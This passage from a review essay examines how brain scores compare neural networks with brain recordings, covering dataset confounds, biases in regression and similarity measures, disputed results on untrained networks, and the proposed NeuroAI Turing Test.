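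The researchers also worked out how an untrained network comes to represent these properties. A nonlinear step in its first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a slightly positive average. Because the researchers sum the network's activity over all the words in a sentence, this offset accumulates and the total grows with the sentence's length. The network represents position through the vectors that GPT-2 adds to each word to mark its place in the text. These vectors are random in an untrained network, but words in the same place still get the same one.

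This explanation is about as complete as any in the field. An untrained language model's score on these recordings reflects surface features, which removes the main support for the argument that the architecture is brain-like.

### What training adds

For the trained GPT2-xl, Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity. The table gives the percentage of GPT2-xl's explained variance in the passage dataset that the simpler features also explain. Each row includes the features from the rows above it.

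| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| + static word meanings | 81% | 90% |
| + word senses | 86% | 93% |
| + sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Static word meanings are represented by one fixed list of numbers per word, so "mouse" has the same list whether it refers to an animal or a computer device. Word senses have a separate list for each meaning. For sentence structure, the researchers averaged GPT2-xl's own activity over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words, so the sentence-structure measure in the last row is based partly on the language model it is meant to explain.

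All of these percentages are shares of small $R^2$ values. GPT2-xl alone reached 0.032 in the first experiment and 0.037 in the second. Length, position and static word meanings together reached 0.025 and 0.040, so in the second experiment they predicted the recordings slightly better than GPT2-xl did.

Feghhi and colleagues correctly conclude that features which ignore context explain most of the match. But a good part of the match still concerns content, because these features include static word meanings as well as surface features such as sentence length. Nobody can understand a passage about beekeeping without knowing what a bee is. In the first experiment, length and position account for 39% of what GPT2-xl explains, and adding word meanings accounts for another 42 percentage points. In the second, the figures are 61% and 29 points.

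A sum of fixed word vectors captures only limited content, though, because it is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The passage data are evidence that GPT2-xl and the brain share information about which words mean similar things, but they provide little evidence that the two combine words into sentences in a similar way.

Word position accounts for 82% of what GPT2-xl explains in the ECoG data, but activity at many of these electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. Every sentence had eight words, so position and accumulated meaning increase together, and the electrodes could be responding to either.

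The same ambiguity affects brain-tuning. If word rate explains much of a recording, gradient descent can reduce prediction error by making the model represent word rate more strongly, which raises the brain score without improving the model's understanding.

### Repeating the ranking

The same group extended the analysis to 45 models, 36 of them from the original ranking, in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, April 2026). A preprint had appeared a year earlier as *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*.

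With contiguous splits, models that process text from left to right, like GPT-2, no longer consistently beat models that process it in both directions, like BERT. Part of the old gap arose because Schrimpf and colleagues represented each sentence by a model's activity at the last token, always a full stop, which put the BERT-like models at a disadvantage on the passages. With that method, 51% of the pairwise comparisons significantly favoured the left-to-right models. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed activity over all the words in the sentence, fewer than 10% did.

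The correlation between next-word prediction and brain score, the main evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction, also disappeared. Among models that use context, it was not significant in any of the three datasets. It returned only when the researchers included static word vectors, which are poor at predicting both the next word and brain activity.

Position, word rate and, for the passages, static word meanings accounted for more than 80% of GPT2-xl's explained variance in every dataset. Adding GPT2-xl to these features improved prediction in about 3.4% of voxels in the passage data, 4.7% of electrodes, and none of the regions in the story data. Three other language models, including one from the Llama family, showed the same pattern.

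These results weaken the evidence from the three datasets, but most of the field uses other recordings. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used these and found shuffled test data in only one. They say their paper is not a verdict on the whole approach. In *Open reviews* (2025), a reviewer of the preprint accepted the criticism of shuffled splits but warned that readers would overgeneralise it. The reviewer noted that Caucheteux and King, who had found the correlation with next-word prediction in other recordings, used contiguous splits. Hadidi and colleagues describe the wider evidence on this correlation as mixed but leaning positive.

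The reviewer also suspected that the three datasets were unusually favourable to simple features. They are small, and much of their material is short passages or isolated sentences. The analyses also keep only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. These areas may be about equally active for any sentence someone reads, which would leave less variation for differences in meaning to explain. Hadidi and colleagues list this among their limitations.

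The small datasets also put the language models at a disadvantage. The two passage experiments have only 384 and 243 sentences, too few to estimate GPT2-xl's 1,600 weights per voxel reliably, while a handful of simple features needs far less data. GPT2-xl might add considerably more with many hours of stories per person, so the 80% figure should not be carried over to larger datasets without a new analysis. Both papers acknowledge this limitation.

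Larger studies often control for word rate and speech sounds, but Hadidi and colleagues found that few control for position. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth noticed a position effect in the first 100 seconds of their podcast stories and excluded that part from the test. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied stricter controls and found that these controls explained the apparent positive results.

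The reviewer also noticed a possible data leak in the critics' work. In the preprint, the researchers seemed to standardise the features over the whole dataset before splitting it, which lets a little information about the test data into training. In the published version, they calculate the averages used for this from the training data alone.

### Word meaning and word order

Researchers can also alter the text that the model receives instead of adding simple features to the regression. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did this with the 627 sentences of the passage dataset. They fitted the readout on GPT2-xl's activity for the original sentences. They then gave it altered versions and tested whether its activity still predicted the brain responses of people who had read the originals.

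| Text given to GPT2-xl | Correlation with the recordings |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| Same words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only ("in", "every", "to", "that") | 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Random sentence | 0.01 |

Reversing a sentence ruins its grammar but lowers the score by only about a quarter, while removing the content words lowers it by over 80%. Kauf and colleagues concluded that the match depends mainly on what the words mean and much less on how the sentence arranges them. The pattern was similar when they also fitted the readout on altered sentences, so testing the regression on an unfamiliar kind of input doesn't fully explain the result.

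However, they used shuffled test data, as they state, and leakage could produce much of this pattern. When other sentences from the same passage are in the training data, recognising which passage a test sentence comes from helps prediction. Content words, unlike function words, identify a passage even in reverse order. Leakage would also explain why another sentence from the same passage works nearly as well as the original. That condition was also flawed because about 54% of its sentences had no partner in the test set to swap with and stayed where they were. A version with larger test sets cut this to 17% and gave the same pattern, but it did not remove the leakage.

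When whole passages were held out, Hadidi and colleagues found that static word meanings improved on position and word rate in 7.6% of voxels, and grammatical structure in almost none. Word meanings therefore still matter more than grammar, as Kauf and colleagues reported, but both effects are much smaller. Position and word rate also explain about 55% of what the word meanings explain, so Hadidi and colleagues consider the passages a poor tool for separating meaning from grammar.

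The recordings may also be insensitive to grammar. The passage dataset has only one fMRI measurement per sentence, so a brain could rely heavily on word order during the few seconds of reading and the measurement could still show little effect of it.

### Is prediction the reason for the match?

Even when models that predict words better also have higher brain scores, this doesn't show that the brain is predicting words. Antonello and Huth (2024) argue this in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* with a deliberately absurd comparison. They tested how well 97 sets of features from language models, translation systems and other language software predicted fMRI recordings of five people who had each listened to about five hours of stories.

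Brain scores were highly correlated with how well the features predicted the next word (0.85), and also with how well they predicted the internal activity of an English-to-German translation system (0.78). If the first correlation is evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words, then by the same reasoning the second is evidence that the brain understands English by translating it into German, even though none of the five participants spoke fluent German.

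Antonello and Huth propose that good features are useful for many purposes. To measure this, they compressed the word-level information behind each set of features into 20 numbers and tested how well those numbers predicted the other 96 sets. This measure of generality had a correlation of 0.86 with brain score, not significantly different from the 0.85 correlation between next-word prediction and brain score. All three rise together so closely that the correlations can't show whether generality or next-word prediction explains brain score. On this evidence, brain scores could simply reflect general competence.

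Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of a single model, GPT-2 Small. The last of its 12 layers is the best at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents such predictions, this layer should explain some brain areas better than any other layer does. Using variance partitioning, they found no such areas. Layer 9 explained everything that layer 12 did, and more. This counts against one version of the prediction theory, in which the brain represents the next word in roughly the form that GPT-2 outputs it. The brain might instead predict at the level of ideas, or too quickly for fMRI to register. They accept both possibilities and say that their results are not evidence against predictive coding, objecting only to the use of brain scores as evidence for it.

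*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), by Yang, He and colleagues, tests two explanations of the layer profile in three languages. It uses recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers, who each listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. The researchers held out complete scanner runs, citing the leakage that Feghhi and colleagues had exposed. For each layer of a multilingual BERT model, they calculated surprisal, which is high when the model gives the actual word a low probability, and intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which the layer's activity varies. If prediction or compression of information explained the brain match, one of these measures should rise and fall across layers with the brain score.

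Neither surprisal nor intrinsic dimensionality followed the same pattern across layers as brain scores. Surprisal fell steadily and dropped sharply at the last layer, and intrinsic dimensionality peaked at layer 10. Brain scores changed little with depth, and most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most regions. The paper describes the small remaining variation inconsistently, calling it U-shaped but also saying the middle layers were best. Surprisal doesn't fit either description.

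Static word vectors predicted the recordings at least as well as BERT did in all three languages. But these vectors come from a different system with different training, so Yang and colleagues also compared BERT's last layer with its own input layer, which represents each word without context. The input layer explained no variance beyond what the last layer explained, but the last layer explained additional variance in 46 of 416 brain regions, so context does contribute something.

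The highest average correlation for any large brain network was only 0.038, or about 0.14% of the variance before any correction for noise. Scores were highest in primary auditory cortex, which suggests that the rate of speech, as well as its meaning, helped the prediction. Scores this low make it hard to detect differences between layers, which weakens the flat profile as evidence against a shared hierarchy.

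Some evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words doesn't depend on ranking models. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) found that adding information about upcoming words improved language models' fit to fMRI recordings from 304 people. Antonello and Huth object that both this result and the early signal that Goldstein and colleagues found could arise because neighbouring words are related. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues have since reported that these relationships between words can explain the early signal without any prediction by the brain (described in Antonello's 2026 commentary, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*).

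*Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (Merlin and Toneva, 2022) provides the strongest direct evidence that more than word-level information matters. Merlin and Toneva altered pretrained language models in two ways and compared the results to control for next-word prediction and information about individual words. Some of the improvement in brain alignment remained. This agrees with the 46 regions in which BERT's context helped, and with Goldstein and colleagues' evidence that context matters. It is also compatible with the reanalyses of short passages, where context contributed a small but nonzero share of the match.

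Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between models and brains remain when the features are reduced to far fewer dimensions. The correlations are therefore not just a by-product of having too many features. This test doesn't rule out sentence length as an explanation, though, because its effect could also remain after the reduction.

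### Swapping the background of an image

Vision researchers face a similar problem. Some of Brain-Score's recordings from monkey IT used images of objects on random backgrounds so that the score would reflect the object. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) tested whether the score does reflect the object.

Their dataset has recordings for 3,200 images, including some that show the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds. They fitted the usual regression and then tested it on 168 pairs of images. The network received either the picture the monkey had seen (the control condition) or a picture of the same object in the same pose on another background (the swap condition). The swap reduced the variance explained by more than half in the four networks they tested. It should have made little difference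 if the predictions depended on the object.

This doesn't prove that the networks and IT work differently. If IT neurons respond to the background, a perfect model of IT would also do worse after the swap, because its input would show a different scene. But the benchmark is meant to measure object recognition, and a network can evidently gain much of its score by matching the monkey's response to the background. Malhotra and Bowers warn that even the score after the swap may be too high, because the object keeps its texture as well as its shape. Many networks classify objects mainly by texture, while people rely mostly on shape.

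## What the similarity measures themselves reward

Two models can contain exactly the same information and still get very different brain scores, even when the stimuli are well controlled. Every similarity measure gives some parts of a model's activity more weight than others, and a model scores higher when the parts that match the brain get the most weight. Ridge regression, the usual readout, is a good example.

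### Why regression favours strong features

Suppose that, over a set of images, an object's shape accounts for 90% of the variance in a brain area's response and its brightness accounts for the other 10%, with the two varying independently. Models A and B both represent only shape and brightness. In model A, the shape feature has a strength of 9 (the sum of its squared values over all the images) and the brightness feature has a strength of 1. In model B, the strengths are reversed.

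Without the ridge penalty, regression would predict the brain area perfectly from either model, because it could multiply the weak feature by a large weight. For a feature of strength $\lambda$ and a penalty $\alpha$, ridge regression recovers only the fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$ of the response that follows that feature. With $\alpha = 1$, it recovers 9/10 for a strong feature and 1/2 for a weak one. It misses 1/10 and 1/2, and squaring these gives the share of the variance lost, 1% and 25%. The total errors are

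$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.034, \qquad \text{B: } 0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.226 .$$

Model B leaves more than six times as much variance unexplained as model A, even though B's activity completely determines A's.

Real networks have thousands of overlapping features, so Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, first split a network's activity into independent directions. Each direction $i$ has a strength $\lambda_i$, and a share $W_i$ of the variance in the brain recordings lies along it. After fitting the readout on $p$ stimuli, the expected error is

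$$E(p) = \sum_i W_i \, \frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\, \frac{1}{(p\lambda_i + \kappa)^2} .$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for every direction. $\kappa$ acts as the effective penalty, which includes the ridge penalty plus an extra amount when data are scarce. If a network has more directions than there are training stimuli, $\kappa$ stays above zero even without a ridge penalty, so the preference for strong directions remains. The formula also implies that weak directions need more data before they help, and Canatar and colleagues warn that a ranking of models could therefore change with the size of the training set.

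The formula was tested on 516 layers from 32 vision networks, using recordings from four visual areas in monkeys. Its predicted errors closely matched the measured ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in V4 and IT and 0.90 in V1 and V2.

Researchers can also use the formula to study why one network predicts better than another. Canatar and colleagues took a trained and an untrained version of ResNet50, a standard image network, and combined the strengths $\lambda_i$ from one with the brain overlaps $W_i$ from the other. For IT, the trained network's overlaps gave a low error with either set of strengths. Training had evidently turned the network's directions towards those in which IT varies. This supports reading a brain score as evidence of shared information, because a general increase in richness would have appeared in the strengths instead.

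The result was different for V1. Early layers of a network usually predict V1 better than late layers do, which researchers often take as a sign that networks and brains share a hierarchy. But when Canatar and colleagues combined strengths and overlaps from early and late layers in the same way, using the early layers' strengths lowered the error, while the choice of overlaps made little difference. At least in these data, early layers seem to predict V1 better mainly because of how their variance is spread.

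### Do richer models simply score higher?

If the spread of variance matters, then perhaps a network can score well just by varying in many directions. The usual measure of this is effective dimensionality:

$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

Models A and B both have an effective dimensionality of 100/82, or about 1.2. Model C, with strengths of 5 and 5, has the maximum possible, 2. With the same penalty, model C leaves 2.8% of the variance unexplained, less than model A does, even though nothing about C is adapted to this brain area.

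In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) found this pattern in real networks. Networks with higher effective dimensionality tended to better predict responses to new images, in both monkey recordings and human fMRI. The result surprised them because a popular view holds that good vision networks compress images into few dimensions. They concluded that it may be better to understand these models through "the richness of their representations rather than the details of their training tasks".

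That would undercut the argument that networks match the brain because they learned the brain's task. But Elmoznino and Bonner also found that high-dimensional networks were better at learning new categories of images, so the brain may need rich representations to do the same. In that case a high score would reflect something like general competence rather than an artefact of regression.

Canatar and colleagues could not confirm the trend, because effective dimensionality predicted error poorly in their data. Their theory explains how this can happen. Models A and B have the same dimensionality but very different errors, because dimensionality does not measure which directions the brain uses. High dimensionality can raise a brain score, as model C shows, but a high-dimensional model may still do badly if its strongest directions are not the ones the brain uses.

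### Grid cells and Goodhart's law

The sharpest criticism of brain scores comes from research on navigation. The entorhinal cortex of a rat or mouse contains grid cells, each of which fires whenever the animal reaches any point in a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The cells are grouped into several modules, which differ in the spacing between points.

Several research groups trained recurrent networks to track position from velocity, a task called path integration, and reported that grid cells emerged. In 2021 Nayebi and colleagues found that such networks accurately predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex, and concluded that the networks were excellent models of it.

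Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this account in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained over 11,000 networks on path integration. Most learned the task, but few developed anything like grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) explain in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that grid patterns appeared only when researchers trained the networks to produce an output signal designed to contain the right spatial pattern. This signal did not improve path integration. Despite their excellent brain scores, the resulting networks also lacked one of the best-known properties of the brain's circuit, its several grid spacings. They had only one spacing, set by the researchers' choice of parameters.

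Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the trained networks predicted the recordings so well simply because they gave the regression a richer set of features than their competitors did. In the published results, the networks' scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of their effective dimensionality.

*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2024) extends the criticism to the whole field. It argues that neuroscientists never settled what makes a model good, adopted predictive accuracy as a stand-in, and then overfitted to it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If researchers keep the networks with the best regression scores, they will end up learning which properties raise linear regression scores. In the example above, they would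 choose model C and might conclude that the brain area gives shape and brightness equal weight.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), including Nayebi, who led the entorhinal study, defend the method in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. They point out that brain scores have levelled off or fallen on many datasets, when they should have kept rising if they were easy to game. The largest gains in score came from real advances in AI, such as networks trained to recognise objects and, later, networks that learn from images without labels. Studies that used both fitted and unfitted measures also tended to reach similar conclusions about which kinds of model do better.

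The two camps also dispute the role of dimensionality. One simple recurrent network predicted the entorhinal recordings well even though its effective dimensionality was low. Both camps cite the entorhinal results and the work of Tuckute and colleagues on human hearing. Scores can generally rise with dimensionality and still include clear exceptions, so dimensionality probably explains only part of the scores.

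A navigation model containing only grid cells predicts the entorhinal recordings poorly. Many cells in this area do not fire in a regular grid pattern, so a model could reproduce the grid-cell modules perfectly and still describe the area as a whole badly.

The levelling-off of scores is a good answer to the charge that anyone can raise them at will, but not to the charge that the score can pick the wrong model. The path-integrating networks scored well without modules even though nobody gamed the score. The regression doesn't test for modules, and researchers found the problem by looking directly for this known biological property. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, draws the encouraging lesson that trained networks have been very useful in this field when researchers combined them with clear experiments and thorough analysis. The critics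 may hold a similar view. A sister version of their paper, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, calls the method "overused" and argues for a more pluralistic approach.

### A near-perfect score without the task

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested what a high similarity score guarantees. They started with random noise in place of a model's activity and used gradient descent to make it more similar to brain recordings from monkeys, according to one measure at a time. During the optimisation, they checked whether a simple classifier could read the variables of the monkeys' task from the noise.

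In two of the five datasets, the monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion, depending on a cue. Anyone studying this task would want a model to represent the current cue. For recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in directing the eyes, Cloos and colleagues could raise the scores for centred kernel alignment (CKA) and unpenalised regression close to their maximum of 1 without the cue becoming as readable as it was in the monkey's brain. Ridge regression did better, but with some penalties it had the same problem, even when the researchers tested it on conditions left out of the fit.

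The reason is again a preference for strong directions. Cloos and colleagues worked out what happens to each measure if one direction of a dataset, with strength $\lambda_k$, turns into noise while everything else stays the same. The score becomes approximately

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{NBS} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i} .$$

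Normalised Bures similarity (NBS) is related to CKA but does not square the strengths. Suppose a brain area has two directions of activity, with strengths 9 and 1, and the cue is encoded entirely in the weaker one. A model that reproduces the strong direction and has only noise in the weak one gets a CKA of 81/82, or 0.99, even though it carries no information about the cue. Its NBS is 0.90. A third measure, angular Procrustes, rotates one system's activity to fit the other as closely as possible and bases its score on the remaining angle. It gives 0.71, the only one of the three scores that would make most readers suspicious.

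There is no general threshold for a good score. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough for the cue to be readable in recordings from prefrontal cortex, but the score had to exceed 0.8 for the frontal eye field. On the prefrontal data alone, the score at which the cue became readable ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures.

The measures also disagree about which models are best. Cloos and colleagues trained several kinds of recurrent network on the dots task and compared them with the recordings. The choice of measure changed both the ranking of the networks and whether they were any closer to the data than simple baselines made from altered recordings. This is consistent with the weak correlations between metrics on the Brain-Score leaderboard. Some disagreements are predictable because a high angular Procrustes score guarantees a high CKA score, at least for the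 frontal eye field data, while a high CKA score guarantees little about angular Procrustes. When a model scores well on angular Procrustes, a high CKA score therefore adds almost no evidence, which weakens the argument from agreement between measures.

Optimised noise is an extreme case. A network that can do the dots task has to represent the cue somewhere, so real models are unlikely to fail this badly. The experiment shows what can score well rather than what trained networks usually do. It is more relevant when the score is the training signal. In all of these experiments, the noise matched the strongest direction in the recordings first and the weaker ones later or not at all. Brain-tuned models might similarly learn surface features such as word rate first, if those features dominate the recording.

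### Can a comparison find the right model?

Nobody knows the correct model of a brain area, so researchers can't check whether a high-scoring model is the correct one. They can instead test a similarity measure on data generated by one of the candidate models. They score all the candidates against those data and check whether the model that generated the data scores highest. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes this procedure, called model recovery, as the gold standard for evaluating such measures. It adds that most model recovery tests for comparisons of networks with brains have used noiseless network activity, which makes the problem much easier than it is with real recordings.

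Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA, found that flexible similarity measures, including linear encoding models, failed to tell specific layers apart even when the networks differed only in their random starting weights. If a measure can't reliably match corresponding layers in two such similar networks, its score is weak evidence about a brain's architecture.

The same problem arises with real brains, because quite different vision models predict their responses about equally well. The models may have converged on the same representation, or the fitting may hide their differences. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (2021) tested 72 models on 16 regions of the human visual system and found that scores improved substantially when the regression could reweight the models' features.

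Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2024) state in *Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods* that a better method would need to predict the recordings accurately and also distinguish the target brain area from other systems. Most published scores measure only predictive accuracy.

### How one result about untrained networks came apart

Several groups have reported a puzzling finding that untrained vision networks match the brain in V1 as well as trained ones do, or better. A series of papers from 2026 shows how much such a result can depend on choices that rarely appear in an abstract.

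In April, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported an advantage for untrained networks. In May, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) followed small convolutional networks as they learned to classify 8,000 tiny images. It used RSA to compare their activity with fMRI recordings of three people who had seen 720 pictures of objects. After one pass through the training images, networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method, had lost 90% of their similarity to V1. Networks trained with predictive coding or a rule based on spike timing, both more biologically plausible, had lost only 25% and 31%, respectively. More biologically plausible learning seemed to preserve more of the networks' similarity to V1.

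In August, Leutenegger reported a bug in the code. Networks of this type contain layers that rescale activity, using the averages of the current batch of images during training and stored averages during testing. For the two plausible rules, the code had left these layers in training mode, so they rescaled each batch of test images by its own averages. This removed the drift that the study was trying to measure. After the bug was fixed, predictive coding reduced similarity to V1 more than backpropagation did (by 0.040, compared with 0.031), which reversed the headline result. Training still seemed to reduce similarity under every rule.

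The same month, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) found that much of this remaining effect depended on image size. The networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide, but the comparison with the brain used versions 224 pixels wide. At 224 pixels, the untrained network's RSA score was 0.030 higher than the trained network's, but at 32 pixels it was 0.001 lower. The gap remained when Leutenegger shrank the images to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, so extra detail in the larger images did not cause it.

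These differences are between very small scores. The untrained network scored 0.053 at 224 pixels, and a table of dissimilarities built only from each image's average brightness scored 0.054.

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traced the untrained network's advantage to a step in preparing the fMRI data. Some voxels respond strongly to almost every image, so all the response patterns share a profile. If researchers leave this profile in, the correlation between two patterns depends heavily on how strongly each image drives V1 overall, which is related to the image's contrast. Leutenegger had normalised each voxel over the whole experiment, but each person's responses to the 720 pictures came from a single session, and that session's average profile remained in the data. Subtracting it reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005.

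Overall response strength dominated the untrained network's table of dissimilarities more than the trained network's. It also dominated the brain's table, and this was enough to make the untrained network's table look like the brain's, even though the untrained network tracked the strength of V1's response to each image no better than the trained one.

Leutenegger then tested the explanation on a second dataset, with eight people. With that dataset's standard normalisation, the trained network scored higher. Leutenegger predicted that the untrained network would score higher once the profile was left in, and it did, in all eight people and by 0.116 on average. Removing the structure due to response strength from both tables eliminated this lead. Leutenegger had recorded the prediction before downloading the unnormalised recordings, so the result is much stronger evidence than another reanalysis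 of the original data would have been.

Of 28 ways of running the RSA comparison on the original data, 5 clearly favoured the untrained network, 9 clearly favoured the trained one, and 14 were inconclusive. With the second dataset's standard normalisation, none favoured the untrained network and 13 favoured the trained one. Ridge regression put the trained network ahead at every setting in both datasets. It avoids this problem because it fits a separate constant for each voxel, which absorbs the shared profile. Canatar and colleagues, also using regression, had found only a small advantage for trained networks in V1.

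One version of RSA still favours the untrained network in the original data, and nobody has identified why. The November analysis retested similarity only at the end of training, not how it changed during training. It also doesn't settle whether other groups' results hold, since their networks and methods differ.

Regression did not provide good evidence for the networks as models of V1, either. In the second dataset, Leutenegger divided each image into a four-by-four grid and described each square by its brightness and local contrast, which gives 32 numbers per image. These predicted V1 with a correlation of 0.417, compared with 0.395 for 512 features from the trained network and 0.342 for 512 from the untrained one. The shorter description has an advantage when there are only 515 images to learn from. Even so, since the trained network predicted V1 no better than brightness and contrast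 did, there is little reason to think its score reflects anything it learned about objects.

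## Holding models to the similarity between one brain and another

A brain score of 0.4 is hard to judge on its own. Dividing it by the noise ceiling helps, but the ceiling is the score that a perfect model of one particular brain would get, and even another healthy brain would fall short of it. Feather and colleagues therefore propose a NeuroAI Turing Test, in which a model of a brain area passes if it resembles that area as closely as the same area in another individual does, on the same measure.

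### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Alan Turing's original test covers only behaviour, and a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a person's. Feather and colleagues add a comparison of internal activity, because very different systems can give the same answers. A model of a whole organism would have to match both behaviour and internal activity, so a model that is clearly better than people at a task would fail. A model of a single brain area only has to match the activity.

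Let $M(X_i, X_j)$ be the measured distance between the recordings of individuals $i$ and $j$, and $X_m$ the activity of the model. The test compares two sets of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{brain}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\} .$$

The model passes if its distances are not systematically larger and a statistical test finds no difference between the sets. Researchers choose the measure $M$, so a model can pass with one measure and fail with another.

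This rule is easiest to pass when data are scarce. With three monkeys and a symmetric measure, each set contains three distances, and a two-sided rank test on three against three can't give a p-value below 0.10, however bad the model is. Passing then depends entirely on the second condition, for which the proposal sets no threshold. Requiring researchers to show that the difference is small, as an equivalence test does, would be safer. Feather and colleagues accept that many models may pass on poor data, but they attribute this to the datasets. They suggest measuring how brain-to-brain similarity grows with more neurons, stimuli and repeats, to find out what better datasets would need.

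By their count, the best models reach about 90% of the animal-to-animal level in monkey IT and mouse visual cortex, and come close to that level in the entorhinal cortex of rodents. They fall well short in the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex and in human hearing and language. The entorhinal result calls for caution, because the path-integrating networks came close to the animal-to-animal level without reproducing the several grid spacings found in real animals.

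The brain-to-brain reference is more helpful in the dispute over Malhotra and Bowers' background swap. Feather and colleagues reply that IT itself represents more than the object's category. Running the same swap with a second monkey in place of the network would help settle the dispute. If the second monkey's recordings lost as much predictive power as the network did, the loss would not count against the network.

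### Another brain, or the average of many

Researchers usually estimate a noise ceiling by comparing one brain's responses to repeats of the same stimulus. Similarity between two brains is normally lower because brains also differ from person to person. The voxel in the first section has a ceiling of 0.60, and the model correlates with it at 0.30. If another person's recordings predict that voxel with a correlation of 0.36, the model reaches half of the ceiling but 83% of the brain-to-brain level.

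The comparison is also lopsided, because a second brain is a noisy predictor and a model is not. To correct for this, Feather and colleagues divide the correlation by the square root of two reliabilities, that of the predictions and that of the recording they are supposed to match:

$$\frac{\mathrm{corr}(\text{prediction from A},\; \text{recording of B})}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of prediction} \times \text{reliability of B}}} .$$

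A simplified example shows how much a model's score depends on this correction and on the choice of reference. Suppose each person's response consists of a shared signal with a variance of 1 and a remainder with a variance of 3 that is unrelated between people. Suppose also that a model's correlation with the shared signal is 0.60.

| Predictor | Raw correlation with one person | Corrected, if the remainder is all noise |
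|---|---|---|
| One other person | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Average of nine others | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Model | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The model's raw score is higher than another person's but well below that of the nine-person average, because averaging removes most of what is unique to each person's recording. If that remainder is noise, the model only appears to beat the single person, and correcting for the noise removes its lead. If it consists of stable individual differences, no correction is needed, and the model is closer to each person than people are to one another. Feather and colleagues compare this to the wisdom of crowds, in that a model trained on very varied data may come to resemble an average brain that no individual has.

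### Ten viewers and 47 vision models

Höfling and colleagues applied both references to fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. They compared 19 areas of visual cortex with 47 image and video models. For the pairwise reference, they used one person's recordings to predict another's, for 50 pairs. For the group reference, they averaged the recordings of nine people to predict the tenth person's.

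With linear regression, the best models reached the pairwise level in most of the visual cortex. The paper describes the benchmark as saturated in almost all regions, but in its table the best model's average equals or exceeds the pairwise level in 13 of the 19. The ratio of the model's average to the pairwise level runs from 0.79 in a motion-related area to 1.33 in an area that responds to objects.

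These ratios are a poor measure of how well the models explain the brain. In V1, a model that reached 110% of the pairwise level had an $R^2$ of only 0.17. Höfling and colleagues also compared the recordings directly, without the correction for noise in the predicting brain, so some models may have passed only because they are noiseless. They suggest that the group reference, which is substantially higher, may be a more meaningful target.

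RSA showed no such saturation. The model with the best overall RSA score, a version of V-JEPA 2, reached 86% of the pairwise level in one region, V6, but only 57% in V1 and 30% in a region that responds to faces. A likely reason is that RSA does not reweight a model's features.

V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting missing parts of videos. Models trained quite differently scored almost as well, including CLIP, which matches images to captions, and VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. Höfling and colleagues resampled the ten viewers to get a 95% interval for the top model's average score. They counted any model whose average fell inside that interval as equivalent to the top model, and most brain regions had several equivalent models.

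This rule probably counts too many models as tied. Some people's recordings are easier than others' for every model to predict, and this variation widens the interval. Comparing two models person by person would cancel out this variation. Still, ordinary scores do separate the leading models poorly.

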